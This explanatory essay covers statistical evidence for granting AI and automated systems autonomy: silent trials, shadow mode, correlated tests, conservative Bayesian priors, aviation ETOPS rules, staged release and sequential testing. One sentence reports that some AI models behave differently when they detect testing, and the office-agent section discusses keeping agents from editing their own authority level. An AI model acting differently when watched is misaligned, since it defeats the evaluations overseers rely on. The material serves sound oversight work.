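The lender could also approve some refused applicants at random to see whether they repay. If it lent $5,000 each to 100 of them and half repaid nothing, the experiment would cost $250,000. In other fields, such an experiment would be too dangerous. For example, a court can't release defendants it considers dangerous just to find out whether it was right.

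Driverless cars also have a version of this problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends partly on how they simulate the other drivers.

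### Consequences that shadow mode leaves out

Even a perfect standard for judging each decision would leave out the effects of acting on it, which in financial markets can turn a profit into a loss. For example, trading software in shadow mode might decide to buy 100,000 shares at the quoted price of $10.00. If the price then rises to $10.03, the log records a profit of $3,000. In a real purchase, perhaps only 10,000 shares would have been on offer at $10.00, and the other 90,000 might have cost $10.05 on average. The trade would then have lost $1,500. A thousand such entries would repeat the same mistake, because other traders never had to respond to the software's orders.

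In hospitals, a correct warning helps only if someone acts usefully on it. One group in van der Vegt and colleagues' review found that sending warnings to the charge nurse, who runs the ward, made no difference to patients, so it sent them to the hospital's rapid response nurse instead. A silent trial could not have exposed this problem, because staff don't see the warnings during one.

*AI as an intervention* recommends trials, ideally randomised, in which doctors use the system, to test whether patients do better. The evidence so far is mixed. Of the six studies in van der Vegt and colleagues' review that reported deaths in hospital, four found fewer after hospitals introduced the software, but only one of those reductions was statistically significant.

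*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research on feedback loops that can make a successful model seem to get worse in live use. The model warns of a danger, doctors treat the patient, the danger passes, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. If developers retrained the model on those records, they could teach it to ignore the kind of patients it had helped. A hospital therefore gets cleaner outcome data while the system runs silently, because doctors don't see its warnings and can't act on them.

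Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour while they are observed may not carry over to autonomous operation.

### How long and how large silent trials are

Seven of the 14 groups of systems that van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed had undergone a silent trial with measured results. The median silent trial lasted 3.5 months, compared with nine months for trials in live care. A 3.5-month trial can easily miss a whole winter, when hospitals are busier and see different patients.

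The number of patients can also be misleading, because only patients who get worse can test for a missed warning, which is the dangerous error. The next table gives the number of these patients in the six silent trials for which the review reports it, with the total number of cases calculated from the percentages. The last column applies the rule of three as if the system had caught every patient who got worse.

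| System | Patients who got worse | All cases (approx.) | Lowest possible limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University (deaths) | 84 | 5,300 | 3.6% |
| Epic (Covid patients) | 103 | 400 | 2.9% |
| Duke University (intensive care or death) | 130 | 4,200 | 2.3% |
| HBI Solutions (deaths) | 255 | 11,600 | 1.2% |
| University of Chicago | 393 | 5,500 | 0.8% |
| Ainsoft, Australia | 407 | 29,000 | 0.7% |

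The Epic trial had far fewer cases than the first Duke trial but gave slightly more evidence about missed patients, because about a quarter of its Covid patients got worse.

Hospitals set the warning threshold mainly by how many alerts staff could handle. At those thresholds, the systems in the review caught only 25% to 63% of patients who got worse. Duke's system for predicting deaths caught about 60% of the patients who died, but with only 84 deaths, the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 70%.

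Four of the silent trials also had results on stored data, and in all four the system did worse on live patients by at least one measure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the smallest drop was from about 0.87 to 0.86 and the largest from 0.88 to 0.73. None was as bad as the kidney model's failure, but a hospital that relied on the stored data would have overestimated the system's performance each time.

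Trials are hard to compare because researchers report such different measures. Van der Vegt and colleagues counted 107 across the articles, and most of those for algorithm performance each appeared in the work of no more than two groups. In the review of eye-imaging products, which covers clinical studies of all kinds, researchers had calculated the necessary sample size in only 22% of studies. The other studies may have had enough patients, but readers have no planned sample size to check them against.

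### When the checker stops checking

In supervised operation, the evidence comes from the people who approve the system's proposals. If a clerk overrules 10 refunds out of 1,000, the system may err 1% of the time, or it may err 5% of the time while a tired clerk catches only one error in five. The log looks the same either way, which is a weakness of any rule that gives a system more autonomy because people rarely correct it.

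Psychologists call the second possibility complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on it and found that it appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias either. A memo asking clerks to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much, but giving them fewer competing tasks might.

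Clinical studies show similar effects. El Arab and colleagues cite a radiology monitoring study that recorded a probable case of automation bias. In another study of brain scans, help from a language model improved doctors' results on average but also led them to wrongly change some decisions.

A shop can measure how well its clerks check proposals by seeding the real ones with some it knows are wrong and counting how many of those the clerks catch. If clerks catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 60%, so the 10 errors they caught in 1,000 real refunds suggest a true error rate of about 1.7%. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to pictures of ordinary bags.

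With 50 seeds, the catch rate itself is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Even so, it is far better than assuming 100%. It also shows how much longer the window has to be. If clerks catch a share d of errors and the tolerable error rate is t, the number of cases needed without a correction is

n = 3/(t × d)

For a tolerable rate of 1%, the required number of cases rises from the usual 300 to 500 if the catch rate is 60%, and to 1,500 if it is 20%.

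The seeded errors have to resemble the errors the system really makes. Clerks who catch a $4,000 refund for a $40 lamp may still miss a receipt from the wrong month. Clerks must not be able to tell which refunds are seeded, and the software has to block any seeded refund that a clerk approves, or the shop will pay it. Seeding should continue for as long as the shop relies on the clerks. People who know that errors turn up regularly have a reason to keep looking, so a catch rate measured during a week of seeding may not last after the seeding stops.

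Another remedy is to hide the system's answer on a random sample of requests until the clerk has decided. This prevents the clerk from simply going along with the system on those requests, though the clerk can still make other mistakes.

### Near-duplicates

Nearly identical cases can add very little evidence, even when an attentive expert has judged them correctly. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their record format with an invented log from a car's safety monitor. Six consecutive entries show the distance to an object ahead shrinking from 24.6 metres to 20.9, at a closing speed of roughly 7.4 metres per second. The six decisions therefore cover about half a second of a single encounter, and counting them as six independent tests would badly overestimate the evidence.

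Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If cases come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n cases are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome in the group says nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always all right or all wrong. Suppose the refund desk's 1,000 requests come from 20 faulty product batches, with 50 customers complaining about each. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 39 independent requests, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean run rises from 0.3% to about 7%. At a correlation of 1 they are worth 20, and the limit is about 14%.

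Kwong and colleagues treated the kidney trial's 523 observations as independent. With about 3.5 observations per child and a correlation of 0.5 between observations of the same child, they would provide as much information as about 233 independent observations.

The formula was made for estimating rates, so it is only a guide to error-free runs. More seriously, nobody can work out the correlation from a log without errors, because there are no errors to check for clustering.

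### What happens without independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what an error-free record is worth when the cases may not be independent. In their model, each outcome can depend on the one before it. If the overall error rate is p and the correlation between neighbouring outcomes is r, the chance of an error straight after a correct decision works out at p × (1 − r). The chance that all n decisions are right is then

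(1 − p) × (1 − p × (1 − r))^(n−1)

When r = 0, this equals (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the rule of three. The table shows the effect of correlation for a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Correlation | Chance of 300 correct decisions in a row | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 600 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 99% | No number is enough |

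In the last row, the outcome of the first decision determines all the others, so 300 cases provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao give the same warning about a nuclear plant's protection system that must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If outcomes are perfectly correlated, a system that misses this target could still have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many tests are run.

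An assessor rarely knows how strongly outcomes are correlated. Salako and Zhao therefore ask only for the assessor's probability that the correlation is positive, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system compatible with that belief. In one example, the assessor gives positive correlation a 5% chance. As error-free tests accumulate, this confidence at first rises almost as it would if outcomes were independent, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that, in their model, this decline always happens if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation.

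If cases are independent, a good system that errs once in 100,000 cases should eventually produce an error. After many millions of cases without one, it becomes more plausible that the cases were all alike, or that nobody would have noticed an error, than that the system was merely good.

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that this decline in confidence does not happen if the system might be perfect. Their example is a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. More error-free tests then never reduce confidence, but confidence approaches a ceiling. If the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, the ceiling is about 93% by their formula, so this assessor could never reach 95% by testing alone. One can hardly claim that AI systems that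 learn from data are faultless, so the exception is of little help in assessing them.

These results describe the most sceptical view an assessor could defend, and the most plausible view will usually be more favourable. They are still a good reason to stop collecting similar cases. Salako and Zhao offer two explanations for a suspiciously clean record. The tests may have been too easy, or the method of judging them may have let errors through. A shop can investigate the first by adding deliberately difficult requests from other branches and products, and the second by planting known errors and checking whether they are caught.

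In the second paper's driverless-car example, a few errors can even help, because confidence can eventually approach certainty after some errors but not after none. An error with correct decisions on either side proves that outcomes are not perfectly correlated and shows that someone is noticing errors. Consecutive errors are worse, and the car then has to drive further before confidence recovers.

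### Logs that don't distinguish kinds of error

A log may record every error without recording its type. The car's safety monitor can raise a false alarm and brake unnecessarily, or it can miss a real danger. Salako and Muhammad asked how much it matters if the log counts both as failures without distinguishing them.

The refund desk gives a simpler illustration. Its system can refuse an honest customer or pay a fraudster. After 10,000 requests the log contains one error, and the manager is considering two possibilities:

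- The system is good. It errs once in 10,000 requests, almost always by refusing an honest customer, and pays a fraudster only once in 100 million.
- The system is bad. It errs once in 1,000 requests, half the time by paying a fraudster.

The conclusion depends on whether the log records the type of error. If it records only "one error", the record is about 800 times as likely to come from the good system as from the bad one, because a bad system should have made about ten errors by now. But if the log shows that the system paid a fraudster, the record is about six times as likely to come from the bad system, because the good one would almost never have made that mistake.

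Salako and Muhammad found the same effect with far stricter targets. They compared assessors whose logs separate the two kinds of error with assessors whose logs don't. Both draw the most cautious conclusion their records allow, and both need 95% confidence that the monitor is reliable enough. Their conclusions are the same until an error occurs, but can then differ greatly. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the kind of error then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't.

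The gap becomes infinite if the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two kinds of error, because no later record can then make up for a single error of that kind. Evidence that even the best comparable systems sometimes make both kinds of error is enough to avoid this extreme result. But the direction of the mistake matters in practice, because the assessor with the coarser log believes the estimate is cautious when it is too optimistic.

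The remedy takes little work if people plan for it before observation begins. For each decision, the log should record the input, the system's answer, the software version, the conditions and the later verdict, including the type of any error. Even published research often lacks basic details. Only 27% of the studies of eye-imaging products reported the model version. If an old log lacks the types of error, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest figure. Two unlabelled errors, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each.

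## Shortening the wait with earlier evidence and staged release

The rule of three counts only evidence gathered during the observation window. By the time the window opens, people have usually tested the system, run it in simulation and seen how similar systems performed. This earlier evidence can shorten the window if those responsible can say how much weight to give it. They can also use staged release, in which an organisation hands over authority in small steps and each step provides evidence for the next.

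### Starting from partial confidence

The radiologists in the contrast-agent example could build a full prior because they knew how often the old agent caused reactions. Few people can do that for a new AI system, and when a record contains no errors, an invented prior can affect the estimate more than the data does.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor makes a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system errs at most once in 10,000 cases". Of the countless priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after accounting for the results, and the assessor claims only that level of confidence.

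Suppose a shop wants 95% confidence that its refund system errs less than once in 1,000 cases. The developers aimed for once in 10,000, and the shop is 90% confident that they succeeded. The least favourable belief consistent with this puts the whole 90% on an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, because a lower rate would make a clean record more likely, and so make that record stronger evidence for the system. It puts the other 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to make the claim false but less likely to produce an error during observation than any higher rate.

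A good system, which errs once in 10,000 cases, has a 92% chance of handling 830 cases without an error. A system that errs once in 1,000 has a 44% chance. An error-free run is therefore about 2.1 times as likely to come from the good system. The odds that the system is good were 9 to 1 at the start, so the run raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

In symbols, let g be the target, b the error rate the shop wants to rule out, and θ the confidence beforehand that the system meets the target. After n clean cases, the lowest confidence is

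θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − g)/(1 − b)]

This formula is Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues for a record with no errors, and it reproduces their figures for driverless cars. They set a target death rate of one-hundredth the human rate and ask for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people. The formula requires 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence that the cars meet the target is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The rule of three requires 275 million.

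The table does the same for the shop. The last column shows how often a system that errs once in 1,000 cases would pass the observation window by luck.

| Confidence beforehand | Clean cases needed | Chance that a bad system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 4% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 0.3% |
| Rule of three | 3,000 | 5% |

Prior confidence shortens the shop's window only if it is above about 56%. Below that, the method requires a longer window than the rule of three. With the short window in the first row, a shop that was wrong to be 90% confident would approve 44% of the bad systems it tested, so the protection comes mostly from the earlier evidence.

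The choice of target also affects how many clean cases are needed. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the error rate is no higher than a target of 0.01%, showing that it is below 0.011% would take about 75,000 clean cases, compared with 27,000 by the rule of three. No number of clean cases can support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has not said how likely the system is to meet a stricter one.

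### What one error does

A single error can turn a strong prior from an advantage into a handicap. The shop's claim that the system errs at most once in 10,000 cases is compatible with the system being almost perfect. An almost perfect system would hardly ever make the error that the shop has just seen. The least favourable belief therefore now places the 90% on the system being almost perfect, and the error removes most of that weight.

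To do this calculation, the shop must state the best error rate it considers possible. If that is one in a million, one error raises the number of cases needed from 830 to about 7,700, compared with only about 4,700 under the ordinary calculation. For cars, Zhao and colleagues use a best possible rate of one death in 10^15 miles, to allow for events no software could prevent, such as a burst tyre. Showing that the death rate is below about 4 per billion miles takes 186 million miles by the formula if nobody dies, and 3.88 billion by their calculation if one person does.

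This may be too harsh on a good system because the assessor was willing to claim so little. An assessor with evidence that even the best comparable systems err once in 100,000 cases could raise the floor and would need fewer cases.

The least favourable belief also depends on the question. Someone who derives it for "is the error rate below 0.1%?" and then reuses it to forecast the average error rate can get a figure that is too low. Zhao and colleagues warn that mistakes of this kind always make the result too optimistic, even though each step looks cautious.

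### Where 90% could honestly come from

The most direct source of earlier evidence is the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of systems that passed the same checks later proved to be as good as claimed, then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Suppose a supplier has installed eight similar refund systems and all eight met the target. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 9 in 10 chance that the ninth will too. But showing that one system errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes 30,000 cases without an error, so the supplier would need long, well-checked records from all eight customers, which few suppliers of AI systems have yet.

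Some of the confidence can come from the system's design. Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems in driverless cars, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If such a subsystem doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The refund desk could similarly have a few lines of ordinary code that block a second refund for the same order or a refund larger than the customer spent. Someone can check those lines completely and be very confident that they prevent those two errors, but this doesn't test whether the system recognises a report of a burn.

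Laboratory scores are much weaker evidence. The hospital warning systems and Doctronic's system did worse on live cases than expected from their earlier tests, so a good test score alone does not give a manager good reason to be 90% confident.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) writes that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. He and Bev Littlewood made this argument about airliners in 1993. When the claim is less than one accident in a billion hours, the flying a manufacturer can do before certification adds almost nothing to what engineers could already claim. Strigini notes that most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type is one of the rare exceptions.

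### When testing is futile

Even an assessor who starts with 10% confidence can reach 95% through testing if cases are independent. If cases may be correlated, testing can be futile for an assessor who starts with low confidence.

In the nuclear example from Salako and Zhao, the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults. If the assessor also thinks there is a 30% chance of positive correlation, the lowest defensible confidence stays at 70%, however many clean tests follow. The clean record is equally consistent with a faultless system and a faulty one that happened to get an easy run of tests.

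Suppose a driverless car has had a few isolated failures, and the assessor suspects positive correlation at least as strongly as they believe the car meets its target. The lowest defensible confidence is then zero, and no further driving can raise it. Salako and Zhao advise such an assessor to find stronger evidence before testing starts.

For AI systems, the suspicion is often reasonable because one misunderstanding can affect thousands of similar cases. An organisation that is only 20% confident in a system should therefore return it to development rather than begin the observation period, which would take months of checking and might be inconclusive.

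### How airliners earn long flights

In aviation, a regulator already accepts earlier evidence in place of observation. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops over an ocean, the crew has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. The American rules on how long such a diversion may take are called ETOPS, short for extended operations.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets limits on how often engines may shut down in flight. The last column below is calculated from those limits, assuming that the two engines fail independently.

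| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops during it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Longer, such as 300 minutes | 0.01 | 5 in 100,000 |

The limit on engine shutdowns gets stricter as the diversion gets longer, so that a longer flight on one engine doesn't increase the risk. For the same reason, the tolerable error rate is lower for errors that do more harm.

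A manufacturer can qualify in three ways, the first of which is service experience. The world's fleet of that aircraft with that engine must build up at least 250,000 engine-hours, and its shutdown rate, averaged over 12 months, must be within the limit. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in about eight months. The FAA may accept fewer hours for compensating factors, such as experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the experience must come from the new aircraft.

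A fleet at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five in 250,000 hours. With exactly five, its true rate could be as high as 0.042 at 95% confidence, about twice the limit. To show with that confidence that it met the limit from hours alone, the fleet could have at most one shutdown. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to list every shutdown with its cause. The manufacturer must generally find a remedy for each cause too, unless the fleet's rate is already low enough.

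The second way, Early ETOPS, needs no airline service. The manufacturer must show how the design avoids problems that earlier aircraft had, test new technology, fly the aircraft on simulated long flights and diversions with an engine out, and track every problem to a solution. The engine rule, as copied in LegalFix's *Section 33.201*, requires a main endurance test of at least 3,000 start-stop cycles plus three simulated diversions. After the propulsion test, engineers take the whole system apart and inspect it.

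The third way combines the two, requiring 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the Early ETOPS programme. Our fifty aircraft would fly those hours in 15 days. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown puts the shutdown rate below 0.2 per 1,000 hours, which is ten times the limit for 180 minutes. The short period of service can therefore reveal only gross problems, and almost all the confidence must come from the design work and tests.

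The rules used to depend more on waiting. According to the FAA (2003), manufacturers normally had to show 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service, then a year of reliable flights with a 120-minute limit, before they could have a 180-minute limit. In May 1994 the agency set special conditions that allowed Boeing's 777 a 180-minute limit from the day it was certified. The FAA listed five elements that together replaced airline service: design for reliability, lessons learned, tests, demonstrated reliability and problem tracking. It considered none of them sufficient alone. The general rules followed in January 2007, in the Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

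Observation continues after approval. A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile (2007) requires manufacturers to keep the fleet's engine shutdown rate at or below 0.02 per 1,000 hours for 180-minute approvals and 0.01 for longer ones.

The comparison with AI has limits. Engineers can take an engine apart and see a cracked blade, but a language model that has handled 3,000 refunds has no worn parts to inspect. A new engine also shares much of its physics with older ones whose records run to many millions of hours. Two FAA practices still carry over to AI. The agency accepts design evidence only in combination, and it keeps counting shutdowns after accepting that evidence. A company that offered a benchmark score instead of an observation window would be supplying only one of the five elements.

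### Letting each step pay for the next

Even 250,000 hours is a small sample compared with the hours an airliner type flies over its lifetime. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the number of flights by the Airbus A320 series at more than 62 million, while test flights before certification might number only a thousand. They suggest that certifiers need a prediction only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole life. If those months go well, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet.

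The calculation starts from the chance f that the software has no dangerous faults. If it has some, it fails at an unknown rate q. The chance of n clean cases in a row is

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. After r clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is the value of this expression for r + m cases divided by its value for r cases. Since nobody knows q, the assessor uses the value of q that makes this chance lowest.

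The table shows the result for a system that has just completed 1,000 clean cases. The middle column is for an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the system was faultless. The right-hand column is for one who was 90% confident beforehand that it errs at most once in 10,000 cases, which is a more realistic claim about an AI system.

| Next cases | Chance that all are right (may be faultless) | Chance that all are right (errs at most once in 10,000) |
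|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 99.6% | at least 98.6% |
| 1,000 | at least 97.4% | at least 88% |
| 10,000 | at least 92.7% | at least 34% |
| 100,000 | at least 90.5% | almost 0% |

In both columns, a short record supports high confidence about a short period ahead. The middle column never falls below 90%, so the argument can continue through the aircraft's life. The right-hand column falls sharply because a system that errs once in 10,000 cases will eventually make an error. A plan for an AI system that depends on a perfect record will therefore fail sooner or later, so those responsible have to decide in advance how many errors to allow at each stage.

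The rule of three gives a way to do that. After n clean cases, another n should produce no more than about three errors on average. A shop could therefore double its volume at each stage, growing from 1,000 refunds to a million in ten stages, and risk about $120 per stage. A bank that did the same with $200,000 transfers would risk $600,000 per stage. To limit the risk to a tenth of that, it could add only a tenth as many transfers at each stage as it had already completed, and would need 73 stages to grow from 1,000 transfers to a million.

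Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied the idea to driverless cars in 2022 under the name "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the company bases the size of each release on a conservative prediction of failure-free driving over a limited period ahead. This contains the risk early on and lets the prediction improve as the cars accumulate safe miles.

The argument holds only if each stage resembles the ones before it. A fleet that adds cars on the same streets meets that condition better than one that moves to a snowy city. Someone must also find the errors in each stage before the next begins, so a lender whose loans take a year to default can begin only one new stage a year. Utah's three phases for prescription renewals are also a staged release, but the state reduces the share of decisions that doctors check rather than gradually raising a limit on the number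 of patients.

### Releasing a car while still unsure

A driverless-car company needs evidence to fully justify releasing its cars, but it can't gather enough of that evidence until they are released. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that the company will have to decide under uncertainty, and set four conditions for doing so.

The first is to do as much analysis, simulation and testing as practical. They imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles of driving based on 100 million recorded miles, then checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. Even then, a kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests.

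The second condition is rigorous engineering. A company can't excuse sloppy ordinary software because nobody yet knows the best way to build the machine-learning parts. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that quality can be low at first because updates will fix the bugs. Third, the company has to learn from operation without waiting for people to die, by investigating near misses, which are far more common than crashes, and fixing their causes. The last condition is a safety culture strong enough to make the company act on what it finds.

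Together these should make the expected level of safety acceptable, but Koopman and Wagner admit that the actual risk may be higher than anyone wants. For example, a fleet might have a 95% chance of being half as deadly as human drivers and a 5% chance of being ten times as deadly. On average it would be slightly safer than people, so it would pass a test of expected safety. But if the company released it for a billion miles at once and the bad case were true, about 109 people would die, compared with about 11 if humans had driven those miles.

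A pilot of one million miles would limit the damage. In the bad case, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.1, so the company probably couldn't detect the problem from deaths alone. But if all crashes rose in the same proportion, the fleet would have about 19 reported crashes where human drivers would have two. The pilot is useful because the company can track these more frequent harms and is prepared to stop if they rise.

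Koopman and Widen's objection that today's road users bear the risk for later ones applies to pilots too. A smaller fleet exposes fewer people, but pedestrians in the first city still didn't agree to the risk. Strigini calls this transfer of risk between present and future users an open ethical question. The objection is weaker when a pilot replaces more dangerous human driving on the same streets, and stronger when the company can't explain how it would detect the bad case. Whether the four conditions are enough therefore depends on who verifies them. Safety culture is the hardest of these to inspect from outside, and a company under pressure to expand has a reason to overrate its own.

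### Two designs for office agents

Two papers apply staged release to agents that do office work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns from one professional. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a shared set of files that all of a company's agents work from, including the files that record what each agent may do.

Both grant authority separately for each skill. In Larsen and Moghaddam's example, a sales agent may decide alone which potential customers are worth pursuing, but it can only draft contract negotiations. This fits the arithmetic of case variety, because a good record on one skill doesn't give the agent authority over another.

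| | Digital Apprentice | Agentic Company OS |
|---|---|---|
| Before any authority | Watches people work, then drafts in isolation | Drafts actions and carries out none |
| Supervised operation | A person approves each output | A person approves each action |
| Autonomous operation | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Acts alone, first with sampled checks and later with audits |
| Promotion | Few and falling corrections, plus a person's authorisation | A person decides, on criteria the paper leaves open |
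| Demotion | Automatic, if corrections become too frequent or inputs too unfamiliar | Automatic, after a severe decline |

In both, only a person can raise an agent's authority, but software can lower it at once. This makes sense if an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time but a late one leads to a bad contract. Larsen and Moghaddam add that the language model must not be able to edit its own level, and that ordinary code should check the level whenever the agent acts. The check covers only which skill the agent is using, so an agent with permission to send emails could still send a harmful one.

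Checking only a sample of actions saves labour but gathers evidence more slowly. If a person checks 5% of actions, it takes 6,000 actions to get 300 checks. When an agent starts to go wrong, the first error sampled will on average be the twentieth it makes, whatever its error rate. Automatic demotion can't happen sooner than that unless the errors are detected in some other way.

The Digital Apprentice has the more definite promotion rule, but the rule has two weaknesses. Weber and Taneja require the share of outputs that a person corrects to be lower than it was three windows earlier, where a window is a fixed number of outputs. Read literally, this rule could never promote an agent that had never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving will also often meet the requirement by chance. If it needs corrections 4% of the time and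 each window has 50 outputs, the later window will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time.

The rule also requires the correction rate to be below a threshold, but the paper doesn't specify a value. Inattentive reviewers can also produce a low correction rate, so Weber and Taneja recommend seeding errors to check for this.

There is very little evidence that either design is safe. Weber and Taneja ran 40 to 60 prompts in each arm of a pilot and had one language model score another's answers. Structured training on the professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topic changed, the score fell to 0.930, and switching techniques brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no significance tests, and the scores measure the quality of drafts before human review. The pilot never promoted or demoted an agent, so it didn't test the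 rules for promotion and demotion.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their position paper has no deployment data. They offer a useful precaution for adoption: practise returning one department to its old tools before a second department adopts the system. They would judge a pilot mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, checked against how often performance declines or people have to reverse the rollout. This measure is less reassuring, because a team measured on speed has a reason to give its agents more autonomy early.

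### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Checking an agent's record against a promotion rule repeatedly gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is a 5% correction rate and an agent's true rate is 8%. In a window of 50 outputs, the agent has a 23% chance of needing two corrections or fewer and passing. Over ten separate windows, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once. The shop that extended its window after every error, in the section on the cost of errors, had a milder form of the same problem.

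A sequential test avoids this by setting a standard strict enough to allow for continual checking of the results. Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. After each case, it updates the ratio of how likely the record is under one hypothesis to how likely it is under another.

Suppose a good refund system errs once in 1,000 cases and a bad one errs once in 100. A correct decision is slightly more likely from the good system, so it multiplies the ratio in the system's favour by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. An error is ten times as likely from the bad system, so it divides the ratio by 10. The shop approves the system if the ratio reaches 20, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise keeps observing.

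| Errors so far | Approve after | Reject if the latest error comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 cases | – |
| 1 | 587 cases | – |
| 2 | 842 cases | case 179 |

Checking after every case does no harm here because each record that leads to approval is at least 20 times as likely under the good system as under the bad one. Summed over all such records, the good system's chance of approval can't exceed 100%, so the bad system's can't exceed 5%. The same argument limits the chance of rejecting the good system to 5%.

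A fixed test with similar reliability would take 630 cases and allow two errors. The sequential test takes about 420 cases on average for the good system, which saves the shop about a third of its checking. For the bad system it takes about 240, so the shop finds the problem sooner.

The saving is smaller for systems in between. If a system errs once in 300 cases, the ratio moves up and down without a clear trend, and the shop may have to observe it for longer than the fixed test would require. A shop can set a maximum number of cases and fail any system that hasn't been approved or rejected by then, which doesn't increase the chance of approving a bad one.

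A sequential test still assumes independent cases and a checker who notices errors. Stopping early also leaves less time for rare kinds of case to turn up, so the shop should run a separate test for injury reports.

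## When a change to the system restarts the count

When a refund system passes its observation window with 300 clean cases, that record covers only one version of the software and one shop's requests. If the developers then replace the language model behind it, the record comes from a system that no longer makes the decisions. A shop that restarts the count after every change may never finish observing, but one that ignores changes may let a faulty update go live without review.

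### How a record goes out of date

The most obvious change is a new model. It can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 requests, the old model gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 8 wrong, including 4 that the old one also got wrong. The update fixes 6 errors and adds 4.

Developers can also change the model's instructions or the software it works through. An instruction to be generous about late parcels may make the system generous to fraudsters too. Nobody had changed the kidney model when it failed on live patients, mostly because the image files had a different format.

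A system's error rate can change without any change to the software if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a shop's system errs on 0.5% of requests about clothes and 5% of requests about electronics. If 95% of requests are about clothes and the rest are about electronics, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. If electronics grow to half of all requests, the rate rises to nearly 3%.

People can also learn to exploit the system. It might, for example, pay without a receipt whenever the customer calls the item a gift. Honest customers rarely stumble on this, so the record looks good until someone posts the trick online and 500 people try it the next day. The old record measured how often people hit the weakness by accident, so it is a poor guide to what happens when they look for it.

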